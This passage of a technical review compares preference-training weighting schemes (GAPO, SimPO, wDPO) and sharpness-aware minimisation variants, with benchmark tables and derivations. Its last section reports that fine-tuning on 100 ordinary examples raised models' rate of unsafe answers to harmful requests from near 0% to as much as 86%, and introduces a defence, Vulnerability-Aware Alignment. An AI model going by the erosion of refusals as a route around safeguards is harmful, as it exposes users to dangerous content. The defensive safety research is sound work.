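$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\nabla M_i(w),\qquad c_i=\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\,\Gamma_i)$$

The factor $c_i$ is the pair's weight in the update. It lies between 0 and $\beta$, so it changes the length of the pair's gradient but never its direction. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cho and colleagues set $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=0.55$, which gives these weights:

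| Anchor Gap | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair weight | 2.06 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The weight falls to half its maximum when the gap equals $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.22 in the Llama setting. For Gemma-2-9B, with $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=0.5$, that point is 0.05, and the weight falls much faster. A pair with a gap of 0.4 has about 5% of the weight of a pair with no gap, compared with 61% in the Llama setting. Changing $\beta$ therefore also changes how much GAPO reduces the weight of fragile pairs.

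Weighting can change the direction of the batch's combined update, even though each pair's own gradient keeps its direction. The three pairs in the earlier example had margin gradients of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2), which average to (1, 1). Weighting them with the Llama settings changes the average to (1.41, 1.52), which points slightly further away from the gradient of the first pair, the most fragile of the three.

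SimPO weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta M_i)$, the same function with the margin in place of the gap. DPO uses $\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the DPO margin. Meng and colleagues point out that SimPO's weight is highest when the model favours the rejected response, and DPO's when the DPO margin is negative. The table compares SimPO and GAPO on four invented pairs, with $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=0.55$ for both.

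| Margin | Anchor Gap | SimPO weight | GAPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0 | 2.39 | 1.59 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.39 | 0.31 |

In the example at the start of the first section, the egg and cover-letter pairs both had a margin of 0.40, so SimPO would give each a weight of 0.97. The egg pair had a gap of 0.02 and the cover-letter pair had a gap of 0.37, so GAPO would give them weights of 1.56 and 1.02.

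GAPO both lowers the weight of fragile pairs and stops raising the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It also keeps giving weight to stable pairs whose margins are already large, whereas SimPO mostly ignores them. That may do little harm in a single pass over the data at a small learning rate, but it could matter in longer training.

### Benchmark results

Cho and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on preference data based on the public UltraFeedback dataset, following SimPO's training recipe. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder, technical ones. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, and AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table gives win rates in percent and includes α-DPO, which blends a fixed reference model with the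 current one and was often the closest competitor.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: GAPO | SimPO | α-DPO | Arena-Hard: GAPO | SimPO | α-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.7 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 22.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.4 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 74.0 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 61.5 | 57.8 | 60.8 |

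GAPO beats SimPO in seven of the eight comparisons and trails by 0.1 points in the other. Several of GAPO's leads are small. On AlpacaEval 2, it is less than a point ahead of α-DPO on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points if each answer is scored as a win or a loss. Testing two models on the same questions usually reduces the error in their difference, but a lead of 0.6 points is still weak evidence.

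In a more informative comparison over three seeds, GAPO averaged 34.51 ± 0.72 and SimPO 31.44 ± 1.37, both about a point below their single-run Mistral scores on AlpacaEval 2. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 5.9 points. GAPO is therefore probably better than SimPO in this setting, but the size of the advantage is uncertain with only three runs of each.

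Most of the other baselines were probably not retrained. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores for DPO, SimPO and several other methods on the Mistral and Llama models exactly match those Meng and colleagues published in 2024. Reusing published scores is common and saves a lot of computation, but differences in software or in the judge can then affect the comparison. Meng and colleagues tuned every baseline carefully because they found that poor tuning could make a method look worse than it is.

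For Llama-3-8B-Base, the February 2026 version of the GAPO paper gives a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.6%, barely above SimPO's 20.3%. A later version's ablations give 23.7% for what appears to be the same configuration. Anyone citing the gain on this model should therefore state which version and which kind of win rate they mean.

Preference training often makes models worse at mathematics. Cho and colleagues tested for this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and ARC-C, a set of science questions.

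| Method | Mistral: GSM8K | Mistral: ARC-C | Llama-3 base: GSM8K | Llama-3 base: ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8 | 66.7 | 55.5 | 65.6 |
| SimPO | 36.6 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| α-DPO | 29.3 | 65.2 | 45.4 | 66.0 |
| GAPO | 40.3 | 66.3 | 56.0 | 67.2 |

GAPO scores higher than SimPO on GSM8K with both models, although DPO beats both methods on Mistral. Meng and colleagues measured 40.5 for the Mistral model before preference training and 35.3 after SimPO, so GAPO seems to avoid most of the loss that SimPO causes. Scores from the two papers are only roughly comparable. For SimPO on the Llama base model, Meng and colleagues report 31.5 and Cho and colleagues report 53.0. The difference probably comes from how the two groups ran the test, and Meng and colleagues suspected that mismatched chat templates affected their maths scores.

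### Training on reversed labels

Cho and colleagues tested robustness to wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in part of the training data. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They flipped pairs at random in one experiment, and in the other they chose pairs by response length so that the labels wrongly favoured shorter responses. They measured reward accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward (50% by guessing).

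Their main competitor was Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO that uses distributionally robust optimisation to allow for unreliable labels.

| Labels flipped | Random flips: DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO | Flips by length: DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
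| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

When labels are flipped at random, GAPO leads Dr.DPO at every flip rate, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 points. These leads are hard to distinguish from noise. DPO's accuracy rises from 62.3% to 62.9% when the flip rate increases from 10% to 20%. More wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about half a point can arise by chance in this experiment.

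GAPO's lead over DPO is clearer, but most of it is present before any labels are randomly flipped. GAPO leads by 3.5 points with no flips and by 2.8 points with 40% of labels flipped, as its score falls by 7.0 points and DPO's by 6.3. GAPO therefore learned this dataset better than DPO at every noise level, but these results don't show that artificial noise harms it less. The original HH labels are also noisy, which may explain part of GAPO's lead with no flips.

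The length-based flips provide better evidence for GAPO. At a 20% flip rate, it scores 58.3%, against 54.3% for DPO and 49.2% for Dr.DPO. At 40%, GAPO and DPO tie at 52.0%, close to chance, and Dr.DPO ranks most test pairs incorrectly. A bias that affects this many pairs becomes a consistent pattern in the data, which a model can learn as stably as a real preference.

### Why wrong labels might do less harm

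GAPO can give a preference pair more weight when its label is wrong than when it is right. Swapping the two responses changes $M_i$ to $-M_i$ at every setting of the model's weights, so for a given perturbation it changes the gap from $\Gamma_i$ to $-\Gamma_i$. If a correctly labelled pair has a gap of 0.4 and a weight of 0.97, the same pair with its label reversed has a gap of −0.4 and a weight of 2.06. This makes the usual explanation of GAPO, that wrong labels tend to produce fragile margins and so get less weight, less obvious than it sounds.

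Reversing one label can also change the perturbation, because each pair contributes to the batch gradient. In the three-pair example, reversing the second pair's label changes its gradient from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The batch average shrinks to (0.33, 0.33) but keeps its direction. The pair's gap goes from 0.071 to −0.071, and its weight rises from 1.48 to 1.69. So a wrong label that conflicts with the rest of the batch can gain influence.

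This effect is probably weaker in real training. In the earlier ranking check, nearly every pair had a positive but usually small alignment with its batch, and much of that alignment may have come from the pair's own contribution to the average. If so, reversing the label reverses both the pair's gradient and its contribution, so the gap hardly changes. The gradient's length also stays the same. The gap can still differ between right and wrong labels if training has changed how the model responds to them. A later section examines which pairs have large gaps.

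Part of GAPO's robustness may instead come from dropping the margin-based weights of DPO and SimPO. As a model learns from mostly correct data, pairs with reversed labels tend to end up with negative margins, and DPO and SimPO give these pairs the most weight. In *wDPO*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on noisy data. Fewer than 30% of the pairs in a batch came to account for more than half of the gradient energy, a measure of how much each pair contributes to the update. The researchers attribute this mostly to reversed and ambiguous pairs.

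Equal weights would remove much of this problem. Reversing a pair negates its margin gradient, so with equal weights, randomly flipping a fraction $p$ of the labels multiplies the expected update by $1-2p$. At a flip rate of 20%, the expected update is 60% as long and points in the same direction. An experiment with equal weights would show how much of GAPO's gain comes from the Anchor Gap and how much from no longer favouring low-margin pairs.

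### Gradient length and flatness as alternative explanations

Cho and colleagues ran two controls on Mistral-7B-Instruct to test whether something simpler than the Anchor Gap could explain the results. The first keeps the same form of weighting but removes the perturbation, replacing the gap in the weight formula with a normalised length of the pair's margin gradient. The second trains SimPO with SAM at a radius of 0.05, without reducing the weight of fragile pairs.

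| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 | 36.6 |
| Gradient-length weights | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| SimPO with SAM | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| GAPO | 35.7 | 40.3 |

Gradient-length weights recover 1.4 of GAPO's 3.6-point gain over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. Cho and colleagues conclude that gradient length matters but does not explain the whole effect. They also tried computing a separate perturbation for each pair, which makes the gap nearly proportional to gradient length. This version scored 33.7 on AlpacaEval 2, lower than the shared perturbation, which points to the same conclusion. On Arena-Hard, however, it beat the shared perturbation, 23.4 to 22.7.

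The gradient-length control does not separate the effect of the pairs' ranking from the effect of the weights' scale. Two scores can rank pairs similarly and still produce very different weights if one varies over a wider range. In the earlier ranking check, gradient length agreed closely with a first-order estimate of the gap, so much of the difference between 33.5 and 35.7 could come from scale. The test would be fairer if the two sets of weights had the same average and spread.

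SimPO with SAM is a stronger challenge to GAPO's explanation. It trails GAPO by only 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is comparable to the spread between seeds (0.72 for GAPO and 1.37 for SimPO). Its single score of 34.9 is slightly higher than GAPO's three-seed average of 34.51. With a spread of about one point, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.8 would take roughly 25 runs of each method. GAPO is still the better candidate overall because it leads SAM by more on Arena-Hard (22.7 against 20.1) and GSM8K, but those leads also come from single scores.

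Using weight perturbations in preference training seems to help on Mistral. But these results do not yet show that reducing the weight of individual fragile pairs works better than training the whole model to tolerate the perturbation.

### Training time

GAPO computes an extra gradient and runs an extra forward pass at each step, which roughly doubles the time per step compared with SimPO. When Cho and colleagues trained Mistral on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, one pass over the training data took about 1.5 hours with SimPO and 3 hours with GAPO.

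| Training time | Method | Passes over the data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | SimPO | 1 | 32.1 |
| 1.5 hours | GAPO | 0.5 | 31.5 |
| 3 hours | SimPO | 2 | 33.0 |
| 3 hours | GAPO | 1 | 35.7 |

At 1.5 hours, GAPO has no advantage. The comparison may be unfair to GAPO, because its run is only halfway through a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end, when models often improve. A GAPO run planned to finish in 1.5 hours might do better.

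The three-hour comparison shows that training SimPO for longer does not reproduce GAPO's score. But a second pass is a weak use of the extra time. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes in preliminary experiments and found that one generally worked best. SimPO with SAM is a tougher comparison, since SAM also roughly doubles the computation per step. A developer with three hours would really be choosing between SimPO with SAM, which scored 34.9, and GAPO, which scored 35.7.

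### Reproducing GAPO

Cho and colleagues did not release code with the latest version of their paper, but they plan to release it on publication. No independent replication appears to exist yet. Anyone who wants to test GAPO must build it from the equations, pseudocode and published settings.

The pseudocode in the February 2026 version of the paper has a sign error, though the equations have the correct sign. The pseudocode takes the gradient of the negative average margin, then moves the weights against that gradient. The two minus signs cancel, so the shift raises the average margin instead of lowering it. To first order, this reverses the sign of every gap, so a developer who copied the pseudocode would give fragile pairs more weight. Outsiders cannot check whether the experiments had the same error without the original code, but the earlier check on the batch's average margin would catch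 it in a reimplementation.

A useful replication would train GAPO, SimPO with SAM, and a version with equal pair weights on the same data, each with several seeds and similar tuning effort. It would also need to record the distribution of gaps, because if nearly all of them are much smaller than $1/\beta$, the pair weights are almost equal and the perturbation can contribute little to the result.

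### Other ways to weight preference data

Several other methods from 2026 adjust the influence of preference data without perturbing the weights. wDPO uses the DPO margin, which training already computes, so it needs no extra forward passes. It treats two kinds of bad pair differently. For pairs that look reversed, it mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the swapped labels:

$$\tilde\ell_i = (1-a_i)\big[-\log\sigma(m_i)\big] + a_i\big[-\log\sigma(-m_i)\big]$$

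The mixing factor $a_i$ is zero for most pairs. The method makes it nonzero for the pairs whose loss would fall most if their labels were swapped, up to a fixed limit per batch. Swapping the labels reduces the loss by $-m_i$, so these are the pairs with the most negative margins. The method waits until 30% of training is complete because early margins are unreliable. For ambiguous pairs, it limits the highest losses in the batch by pulling them towards a threshold.

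wDPO can affect a reversed pair more strongly than GAPO can. Apart from the factor $\beta$, the pair's coefficient in the update becomes $\sigma(-m_i)-a_i$. With a margin of −2, the coefficient is 0.88 without mixing, 0.38 at $a_i=0.5$ and −0.12 at $a_i=1$. A negative coefficient trains the model towards the response labelled as rejected. GAPO's pair weight is always positive, so GAPO can at most ignore a wrong label. But a correct pair that the model finds very hard also has a negative margin, so wDPO may partly reverse it.

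*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) models labelling errors explicitly, assuming that a true preference can be flipped with a probability that depends on the pair and on which response is really better. It then uses the form of the ideal weights under that model to guide the weights learned during training. Its assumption about noise is therefore open to inspection, whereas GAPO assumes that noisy pairs are often fragile without modelling how the errors arise.

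Other methods weight individual tokens. Token weights can reduce the influence of an irrelevant passage while keeping the rest of the response, which a single weight per pair cannot do. *PORT* (2026) derives its weights by minimising upper bounds on the gradient bias, which is the difference between the weighted gradient on noisy data and the gradient that correct labels would give. *GAW-PO* (2026) bases its weights on how the tokens' gradients align. It reports results over three seeds and compares them with SimPO and three other token-weighting methods, but not with GAPO.

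*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses alignment in the opposite way from GAPO. It selects pairs whose DPO updates point in the same direction as the gradient of a user's expected satisfaction. GAPO gives less weight to pairs that align closely with their batch, because they have a larger gap, other things being equal. The two policies conflict if the batch direction is a good guide to what users want.

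## Letting fragile examples shape the perturbation used in training

GAPO uses perturbations to decide how much each preference pair counts in the training update. δ-SAM, a version of SAM, weights examples unequally only when it computes the perturbation, then weights them equally when it updates the model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, posted in 2021 and published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2022.

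### Why separate perturbations are stronger and slower

SAM shifts the weights once for the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues wanted the effect of a separate worst-case shift for each example. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $\ell_i$, the two objectives are related by

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(w+\epsilon)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\|\epsilon_i\|_2\le\rho}\ell_i(w+\epsilon_i)$$

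This holds because no example's loss at the shared shift can exceed its own maximum. The two sides are equal only if a single shift is the worst for every example. To first order, the loss rises by $\rho$ times the length of the average gradient on the left, and by $\rho$ times the average of the individual gradients' lengths on the right. For 16 mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length, the rise on the right is four times as large.

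Training with separate shifts takes $2N$ forward and $2N$ backward passes per batch. Zhou and colleagues timed the methods on MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, using BERT-base (a text model from 2018 with about 110 million weights) and batches of 16. With the same number of passes over the data, training took 105 minutes with separate shifts, 15 with δ-SAM and 12 with SAM. In the accuracy comparison below, the version with separate shifts got twice as many passes over the data because the default number left it undertrained, so it took about 14 times as long to train as δ-SAM.

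### From separate perturbations to a weighted batch

The derivation starts from a strong assumption about each example's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss:

$$H_i = h_i\,\nabla\ell_i\,\nabla\ell_i^\top,\qquad h_i>0$$

This means that the loss curves only along the example's own gradient, and that it curves upwards there. The example's worst shift is $\epsilon_i=\rho\,\nabla\ell_i/\|\nabla\ell_i\|_2$. Holding these shifts fixed, the gradient of the average rise in loss is

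$$G=\frac1N\sum_i\big[\nabla\ell_i(w+\epsilon_i)-\nabla\ell_i(w)\big]\approx\frac1N\sum_i H_i\epsilon_i=\frac{\rho}{N}\sum_i h_i\|\nabla\ell_i\|_2\,\nabla\ell_i$$

The result is a weighted sum of the ordinary gradients. The developer can compute its direction in one backward pass by multiplying each loss by $q_i=h_i\|\nabla\ell_i\|_2$ and treating that weight as a constant. δ-SAM uses this direction for its shared perturbation, $\epsilon=\rho\,G/\|G\|_2$.

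For any shared perturbation, the gradient of the average rise is approximately $\bar H\epsilon$, where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian. With δ-SAM's choice, its product with $G$ is proportional to

$$G^\top\bar H\,G=\frac1N\sum_i h_i\,(\nabla\ell_i^\top G)^2$$

This product is positive unless $G$ is zero, so a small step that reduces the rise under the shared shift also reduces the average rise under separate shifts. The paper describes the assumed Hessians as positive definite, which a rank-one matrix can't be when there is more than one weight, but the conclusion still holds. The guarantee is weak, however, because a positive product only means the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart.

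The weight $q_i$ is the relative rate at which an example's gradient grows along its own direction, and it can rank examples differently from fragility. Suppose a model has two weights, and example A has gradient (3, 0) and $h=1$, while example B has gradient (0, 1) and $h=9$. At a radius of 0.05, A's worst shift raises its loss by 0.161 and B's raises its loss by 0.061, so A is more fragile. Yet δ-SAM gives B three times the weight, because $q$ is 3 for A and 9 for B.

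| Perturbation | Direction | Growth of A's gradient | Growth of B's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, equal weights (SAM) | (0.95, 0.32) | 14% | 14% |
| Shared, δ-SAM weights | (0.71, 0.71) | 11% | 32% |
| Separate | Each example's own | 15% | 45% |

The update is an unweighted average of these enlarged gradients. B still influences the update more under δ-SAM than under SAM, because δ-SAM's perturbation moves the model further in the direction that increases B's gradient.

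δ-SAM's perturbation is a weaker attack on the batch's average loss than SAM's. Equal weights already give the largest first-order rise in that average, which is 0.079 in this example, against 0.071 with the δ-SAM weights. The argument for δ-SAM therefore depends on the update it produces, which is closer to the update from separate perturbations.

### Estimating the weights with random noise

Computing $h_i$ and the gradient length directly would require a backward pass for every example. Zhou and colleagues instead draw one random vector $r$ for the batch, scale it to length $\rho$, and measure each example's loss at three points:

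$$q_i\approx\frac{|\ell_i(w+r)+\ell_i(w-r)-2\ell_i(w)|}{\max\big(|\ell_i(w+r)-\ell_i(w-r)|,\ \eta\big)}$$

The numerator measures curvature and the denominator measures slope. The constant $\eta$ prevents division by a number close to zero, and was set to 0.0001 or 0.0005 in their main experiments.

Suppose an example's loss is 0.500 at the current weights, 0.530 at $w+r$ and 0.480 at $w-r$. The numerator is 0.010 and the denominator is 0.050, so the weight is 0.20. If the shifted losses were 0.520 and 0.490, the numerator would stay the same but the denominator would be 0.030, giving a weight of 0.33.

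The paper's derivation omits a factor of 4. For a quadratic loss, $\ell_i(w+r)-\ell_i(w-r)=2\,\nabla\ell_i^\top r$, so the expected square is $4\sigma^2\|\nabla\ell_i\|_2^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each entry of $r$. The paper gives $\sigma^2\|\nabla\ell_i\|_2^2$. The omission affects only how to interpret $\eta$, because it rescales every weight equally and δ-SAM then sets the perturbation's length to $\rho$.

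Noise is a bigger problem. Under the paper's assumption, and ignoring $\eta$, the estimate from one draw is $\tfrac12 h_i|\nabla\ell_i^\top r|$. Its average is correct up to a constant factor, but its standard deviation is about 76% of that average. If two examples have equal true weights and gradients at right angles, there is a 41% chance that one gets more than three times the other's estimated weight. Averaging 16 draws would cut the standard deviation to about 19% of the average, but would take 33 forward passes instead of three.

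Rounding may matter too. In BERT-base, a random vector of length 0.05 moves the model only about 0.000005 along any particular direction. If the loss has curvature 500 along its gradient (an invented figure) and none elsewhere, the numerator is about $10^{-8}$. Neighbouring float32 values between 0.5 and 1 are $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so rounding error would be larger than the numerator. Real losses curve in many directions, which could make the numerator much larger. A developer can check by estimating the weights twice, averaging over many draws each time, and comparing the two sets. As in scoring, dropout should be off during these passes.

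Real losses can also curve downwards. The absolute value in the numerator then gives the example a positive weight, although the derivation implies a negative one.

### How δ-SAM performed

Zhou and colleagues tested δ-SAM on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, with BERT-base and the larger RoBERTa-large.

| GLUE average | Ordinary training | SAM | δ-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
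| BERT-base | 82.9 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.9 | 89.6 | 90.1 |

These averages use the best of five runs on each task's development set, which favours methods with more variable results. The researchers also chose settings by grid search, and δ-SAM has an extra setting, $\eta$, with four candidate values.

The comparison with separate perturbations is more informative because it includes the median run. It covers MRPC and RTE. RTE is a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. The adversarial loss is the average loss when each example gets its own worst shift of length 0.05.

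| Method | MRPC: median (best) accuracy | RTE: median (best) accuracy | MRPC: adversarial loss | RTE: adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6 (85.3) | 67.9 (68.2) | 1.93 | 2.97 |
| SAM | 86.8 (88.2) | 68.6 (69.3) | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| δ-SAM | 87.5 (89.5) | 69.3 (72.2) | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Separate perturbations | 88.2 (89.7) | 70.0 (71.5) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

On RTE, δ-SAM beats SAM by 2.9 points when comparing their best runs, but by 0.7 when comparing their medians. RTE's development set has 277 examples, so 0.7 points is two more correct answers. δ-SAM closes about a quarter of the gap in adversarial loss between SAM and the version that computes a separate perturbation for each example. That version was trained for twice as many passes over the data, so we can't tell from the table how much of its remaining lead over δ-SAM comes from longer training.

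Zhou and colleagues also trained models to judge how similar two sentences are, and for this task they reported averages over five seeds. δ-SAM beat SAM by 0.1 to 0.4 points, depending on the model and on whether they added noise to the inputs. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but small.

Across the GLUE tasks, δ-SAM took 18% longer than SAM on average, ranging from no extra time to 61% longer. The average is lower than a count of passes would suggest. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a SAM step takes as long as six forward passes, so δ-SAM's three extra forward passes would add 50%. But these extra passes run faster than normal ones because they don't store anything for backpropagation.

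All these models are small and old by present standards, and there appears to be no published test of δ-SAM on a current large language model. Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that most versions of SAM that use less compute haven't been tested in fine-tuning. The closest recent evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who found that GAPO did worse with one-pair perturbations, but GAPO uses perturbations only to score pairs.

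### Why smaller groups help

SAM can split a batch into groups of $m$ examples, compute each group's gradient at its own perturbed weights, and average these gradients for the update. Foret and colleagues found that SAM tends to generalise better with smaller groups, an effect called m-sharpness. Using a separate perturbation for each example is the extreme case, $m = 1$. Luo, Harandi and colleagues measured the effect with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes.

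| Examples per perturbation | Test accuracy | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 78.15% | not reported |
| 128 (ordinary SAM) | 78.90% | 13.6 |
| 64 | 79.35% | 26.4 |
| 32 | 80.02% | 49.9 |
| 16 | 80.47% | 92.2 |
| 8 | 80.72% | 175.5 |

Their explanation is simplest for a variant of SAM whose perturbation is $\rho$ times the group's gradient, without scaling to a fixed length. For small learning rates and radii, training then behaves approximately as if it were minimising

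$$L(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\nabla L(w)\|_2^2+\frac{\rho}{2m}\,\mathrm{tr}\,V(w)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,V$ is the average squared distance between an individual example's gradient and the mean gradient. The last term penalises disagreement between examples. It comes from the expected squared length of a group's average gradient, $\|\nabla L\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\,V/m$. Reducing the groups from 128 examples to 8 makes this penalty 16 times as large, while computing the perturbation from the whole training set removes it.

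Ordinary SAM has no equally simple formula, but Luo, Harandi and colleagues find the same pattern. Separate perturbations penalise disagreement between gradients most strongly, so they might help even if no particular example needs special treatment.

### Weighting by gradient length

To get some of the benefit of small groups from a single, faster shared perturbation, Luo, Harandi and colleagues proposed reweighted SAM (RW-SAM), which gives examples with longer gradients more influence over the perturbation:

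$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\lambda\|\nabla\ell_i\|_2)}{\sum_j\exp(\lambda\|\nabla\ell_j\|_2)}$$

The method normalises the gradient lengths before applying this formula. With $\lambda=0.5$, an example whose normalised length is 1 greater than another's gets 1.65 times the weight. As in δ-SAM, the update itself is unweighted.

RW-SAM estimates gradient length from the change in loss under one random shift that moves every weight up or down by the same small amount. This takes one extra forward pass, or about a sixth more computation than SAM. Because it uses only one random shift, the estimate is about as noisy as δ-SAM's. In the ResNet-18 runs, each weight moved by 0.001, so the shift had a length of about 3.3, far longer than the training perturbation of 0.1. A long shift avoids rounding problems but makes the linear approximation less accurate.

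On CIFAR-100, RW-SAM raised ResNet-18's accuracy from SAM's 78.90% to 79.31%, at 15.2 seconds per pass. That accuracy is close to the result with groups of 64, but the gain over SAM is less than a quarter of the gain from groups of 8. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, averaged 80.4 on GLUE with ordinary training, 80.0 with SAM and 80.9 with RW-SAM.

It is unclear how much of these gains comes from favouring the right examples. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) cites work in which random noise of a suitable size, added to the model's weights, was a strong regulariser by itself. The noisy example weights in δ-SAM and RW-SAM also add randomness to the perturbation. Shuffling these example weights within each batch would keep that randomness but remove the link to particular examples.

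*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited* (Yue, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WSAM, which is easy to confuse with these methods. WSAM changes the weight of overall sharpness relative to the ordinary loss, but it does not weight individual examples.

### Leaving vulnerable examples out at first

Curriculum learning usually trains on easy examples first and adds harder ones later. Aizawa and Hayashi (2025), in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, combined it with SAM for image classifiers. Their method gives each example a weight of 0 or 1 in both the perturbation and the update, so an example with weight 0 has no influence at that stage.

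Their difficulty score measures how much the loss changes after a small adversarial change to the image, rather than to the model's weights, and divides that by the original loss. They chose it because SAM makes both losses and input gradients uniformly small late in training, so those measures stop separating easy examples from hard ones. However, dividing by the original loss can give high scores to examples whose loss was already low. An example whose loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51 scores about 50, while one whose loss rises from 1 to 2 scores about 1, although its loss rose twice as much.

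On CIFAR-100, with a schedule called symmetric self-paced learning, the method raised ResNet-18's accuracy from SAM's 78.99% to 79.89%. Two other networks gained 0.01 and 0.27 points. Flatness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Aizawa and Hayashi measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and got 9.47 for SAM alone and 19.92 with the symmetric schedule. A simpler schedule gave a flatter model, with an eigenvalue of 7.49, but did not improve ResNet-18's accuracy.

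### What the weights would favour in preference training

δ-SAM and RW-SAM would treat wrongly ranked preference pairs in opposite ways. Take the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ with a DPO margin $m$, and suppose the margin is nearly linear in the model's weights over the radius. δ-SAM's assumption about the Hessian then holds, with $h=e^{m}$, and its weight is $q=\sigma(m)\|\nabla m\|_2$. This weight is small when the model favours the rejected response. RW-SAM's weight increases with the length of the loss gradient, $\sigma(-m)\|\nabla m\|_2$, which is large for the same pair.

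A pair's pull on the perturbation is its weight times the length of its loss gradient. For three pairs with margins of −2, 0 and 2 and equally long margin gradients, the shares of the total pull are:

| Method | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| δ-SAM | 23% | 54% | 23% |

RW-SAM would increase the first pair's share above 59%. If that pair's label is reversed, the error influences the perturbation less under δ-SAM than under SAM, and more under RW-SAM. If the pair is correct but hard, δ-SAM reduces the influence of an example that the model still needs to learn. These calculations use exact weights, and the difference could easily be lost in estimates from a single noise draw.

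## Training more on safety examples that later fine-tuning erases

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and customers then often fine-tune the models for their own tasks. This later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new training data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives an answer that a judge model rates as unsafe, rose from 6% to 75%. In two versions of the model with extra safety training, it rose from 0% to 86% and from 0% to 60%.

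Fine-tuning harmed other abilities less than safety. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same fine-tuning lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 74% to 70%, but raised the attack success rate from 7% to 64%. Fine-tuning only a LoRA module kept the Llama model's attack success rate at 2% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 45% after 5,000. Using a variant of SAM during the later fine-tuning also helped only partly, lowering the rates of the two Llama versions given extra safety training from 86% to 78% and from 60% to 42%.

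Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) changes the safety training instead, before any customer gets the model. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that later fine-tuning erases some safety examples far more readily than others. VAA therefore first identifies the easily erased examples, then trains more on them.

### Counting how often an example is lost

Each safety example pairs a harmful prompt with a safe response. VAA starts with a model that has already trained on these examples and simulates what a customer might do. It fine-tunes the model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. At $T$ points along the way, the model answers every safety prompt again, and a classifier marks each answer as harmful (1) or safe (0). The count for example $i$ is

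$$\text{ForgotNum}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(\text{HS}_i^t>\text{HS}_i^0\big)$$

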